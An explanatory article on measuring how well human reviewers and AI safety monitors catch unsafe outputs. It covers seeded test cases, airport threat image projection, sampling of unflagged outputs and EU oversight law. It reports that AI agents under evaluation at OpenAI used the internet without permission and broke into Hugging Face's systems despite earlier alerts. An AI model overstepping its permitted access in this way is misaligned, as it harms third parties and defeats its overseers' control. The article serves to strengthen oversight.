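The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats a high agreement rate as a reason for auditors to look more closely. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were judging for themselves, because the system may have been right that often.

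Managers can also change the override rate without changing reviewers' judgement. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help job seekers received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. A low override rate in those offices would be a poor measure of how many errors the advisers had noticed.

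A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% in a month, the AI may have improved, or reviewers may be letting more errors through or rejecting fewer correct results.

### Placing known cases in ordinary work

A seeded case is one with a known answer that a team places among a reviewer's ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Unsafe seeds measure the hit rate under working conditions, and safe seeds measure the false-alarm rate. Someone has to write or collect the cases, and reviewers have to spend time on them. The software also has to withdraw each seed before anyone acts on it, or someone could call the police about a fictional threat.

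Seeding is slow if seeds are rare. A reviewer who judges 100 cases a day, 1% of them unsafe seeds, needs 100 working days to see 100 seeds. More seeds would give a quicker answer but take more time away from real cases.

Seeding would also make unsafe cases more common. If one ordinary case in 1,000 is unsafe, adding 1% unsafe seeds raises the unsafe share about elevenfold. People tend to catch a larger share of unsafe cases when those cases are more common, so seeding may improve the reviewers' work while it lasts. But the hit rate measured during seeding would then overestimate the share they would catch without it.

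### What airports have learned from artificial threats

Airports have used seeding for decades, under the name threat image projection (TIP). Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The security officer, or screener, presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the screen immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A message also appears when a screener fails to spot an artificial threat in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance*). EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

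Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues reported the largest test of these scores in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many threats each screener had to see before the scores were reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

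| Reliability | Artificial threats needed per screener, first six months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, enough to compare groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8, the minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9, better for such decisions | 357 | 728 |

On average, a screener saw 345 artificial threats in six months. But in the last six months, about 82% of the screeners in the analysis saw too few for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. An airport that used those scores to choose who needed retraining would have been choosing partly by luck.

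Screeners needed more threats later on because their average hit rate had risen, narrowing the gap between good and poor screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the pictures. A screener who worked throughout the four years at the average rate would have seen about 2,800 artificial threats. These threats came from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

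Screeners' TIP scores predicted how well they found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry past them. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real items. Seeded cases may therefore be better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real cases they miss.

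One reason is that some artificial threats are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP pictures. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had put the threat in a bag.

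A follow-up with 83 other screeners, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), tested how much this mattered. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find. Yet the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

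The same could happen with AI outputs. A seeded command that erases a database may look exactly like a real one, but it is a poor test if it appears in a ten-line log when real ones tend to come at the end of long sessions. Teams should copy the context of real unsafe cases as carefully as the cases themselves.

Immediate feedback gives screeners practice that real threats are too rare to provide. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no artificial threat. A reviewer of AI flags could similarly come to assume that every alarming case is either a test or a false alarm. Covert tests can counter this, because the threat still seems real after the screener reports it. An AI team could get a similar effect by delaying feedback on some seeds until another person has investigated them.

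The EDPS recommends TIP as a way to keep overseers alert. TIP may well do that, but the four-year study had no group of screeners without it. The study therefore can't show whether TIP improves detection, though it does show that the scores are informative.

TIP at this airport also produced no usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, including many rejected for other reasons, such as oversized bottles. A screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect TIP score. Some systems instead show prepared pictures of whole bags, which can include harmless ones. AI teams can likewise seed safe look-alikes as well as unsafe cases.

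### Auditing what nobody flagged

Seeds show how reviewers handle dangers the team has thought of. To find other dangers, somebody has to read a random sample of real outputs, including those the monitor didn't flag.

A random sample of unflagged outputs can contain no unsafe ones even when some were missed. If a share r of the unflagged outputs is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a sample of 3,000 and one in 1,000 outputs unsafe, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 3,000 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to about one in 1,000. When a sample contains no unsafe outputs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

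In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, the monitor flagged 2,088, including 90 unsafe ones, and left 97,912 unflagged. If reviewers audited 3,000 of the unflagged outputs and found none unsafe, there could still be up to about 98 unsafe outputs among the 97,912. The monitor's hit rate could then be anywhere from 48% to 100%. At two minutes per output, the audit would take 100 hours.

Only ten of the unflagged outputs in the example are unsafe, so an audit of this size would find none of them about 74% of the time. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three of them, but reading it would take 1,000 hours. If the team samples more heavily just below the monitor's threshold, where misses are more common, it has to weight the results by how many outputs each part of the sample represents.

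These limits also assume that the auditors notice every unsafe output they read. If they catch only 60%, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is compatible with an unsafe rate as high as one in 600. Auditors therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, and they should also be tested with a few seeded cases.

The reviewer's misses take much less work to find than the monitor's. In the example, she clears 1,816 flagged outputs, of which 18 are unsafe, or about one in 100, compared with one in 9,800 among the unflagged outputs. A sample of 300 cleared flags would take ten hours to review and contain about three of her misses.

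People may read only a tiny fraction of the AI work that a company monitors. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's disclosures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work records went to a person for review, or 100 to 1,000 in every 10 million. That share could be low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most misbehavior, so it doesn't show how many unsafe records went unflagged. At Anthropic, people read about 50 flagged records a week. At that rate, they would need 60 weeks to read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged records instead.

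The EDPS adds that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has happened, and doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. It recommends reading more of the cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and checking that the sample covers different groups of people.

### Using second reviewers and later outcomes

A second reviewer can catch some of the first one's misses, but the team has to read more. Whether false alarms rise or fall depends on how the team combines the two judgements. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of unsafe cases and rejects 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

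| Rule | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Reject if either objects | 96% | 19% |
| Reject only if both object | 64% | 1% |

Real reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, so a second opinion will usually change these rates by less than the table suggests. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who check a colleague's decision from those who judge the same case separately. Checking a colleague's decision is suitable when there is time to reflect, but the first answer may sway the second reviewer. Judging the case separately avoids this.

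When two reviewers check the same cases, a team can also estimate how many unsafe cases both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 unsafe cases and the other finds 45, with 30 on both lists. The first reviewer found 30 of the second's 45, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all unsafe cases, there are about 60 in total. Together the reviewers found 55, so both missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because a case that one reviewer misses is more likely to be hard for the other.

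Checking reviewers against later outcomes takes less reading, but the results take longer to arrive. A software team can trace each outage back to the code that caused it and check whether a reviewer approved that code. This finds real misses, including kinds that nobody would have thought to seed. The count is a minimum, because it leaves out misses that did no harm and misses whose harm nobody reported. The team also learns little about rejected cases, since nobody sees what a blocked command would have done.

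### When people see a warning and don't stop the danger

Unsafe activity sometimes continues even after the monitor flags it and people look at the flag. A team that records this as a missed case may pay for a better monitor or more detection training when the failure was in the decision people made next.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes earlier warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Incident responders traced the activity to one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

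After a service failed late on 4 July, monitoring raised another alert. This time the responders found a serious security breach, took the affected service offline and added protections. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' actions were. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluations only after a further alert on 19 July.

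Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had also seen agents use the internet without permission in May. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The monitor's alert on 27 June was a hit. The on-call responders identified where the activity came from, so they didn't simply overlook it. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, whether their response counts as a miss depends on the question they had to answer and what they could have known at the time.

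A log that records only whether somebody reviewed an alert can make poor handling look like a success. Teams should also record when a person read each flag, what they concluded, what they did and who had the authority to do more. If a monitor flags 90% of unsafe cases, reviewers recognise 80% of those and staff act on 75% of the cases reviewers recognise, the organisation stops 54% of unsafe cases. If staff acted on every case reviewers recognised, the organisation would stop another 18 of every 100 unsafe cases with no improvement in detection.

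OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

The second limit makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. That should reduce misses but cause more false alarms. Suppose five of 100 serious alerts are genuine, and staff can clear 60 of the 95 false ones in time. If they recognise all five genuine alerts or remain unsure about them, they will pause 40 activities, 35 of them harmless. Those unnecessary pauses may be worth accepting to prevent a break-in. Staff could also clear a genuine alert too quickly to meet the deadline, so OpenAI would need to check the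 alerts they clear as well as count the pauses.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This covers only one known incident, so it doesn't provide a miss rate for other incidents or a false-alarm rate. Earlier notice might not have been enough, since staff had investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the evaluation continue.

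### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires builders to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

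These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. But under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Requiring both to agree should reduce wrongful identifications but increase missed matches.

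The EDPS's 2025 analysis, which offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation, suggests telling overseers which type of error deserves more attention in their job. It also advises against blaming an individual for a missed alert before asking why the organisation gave them so many to handle.
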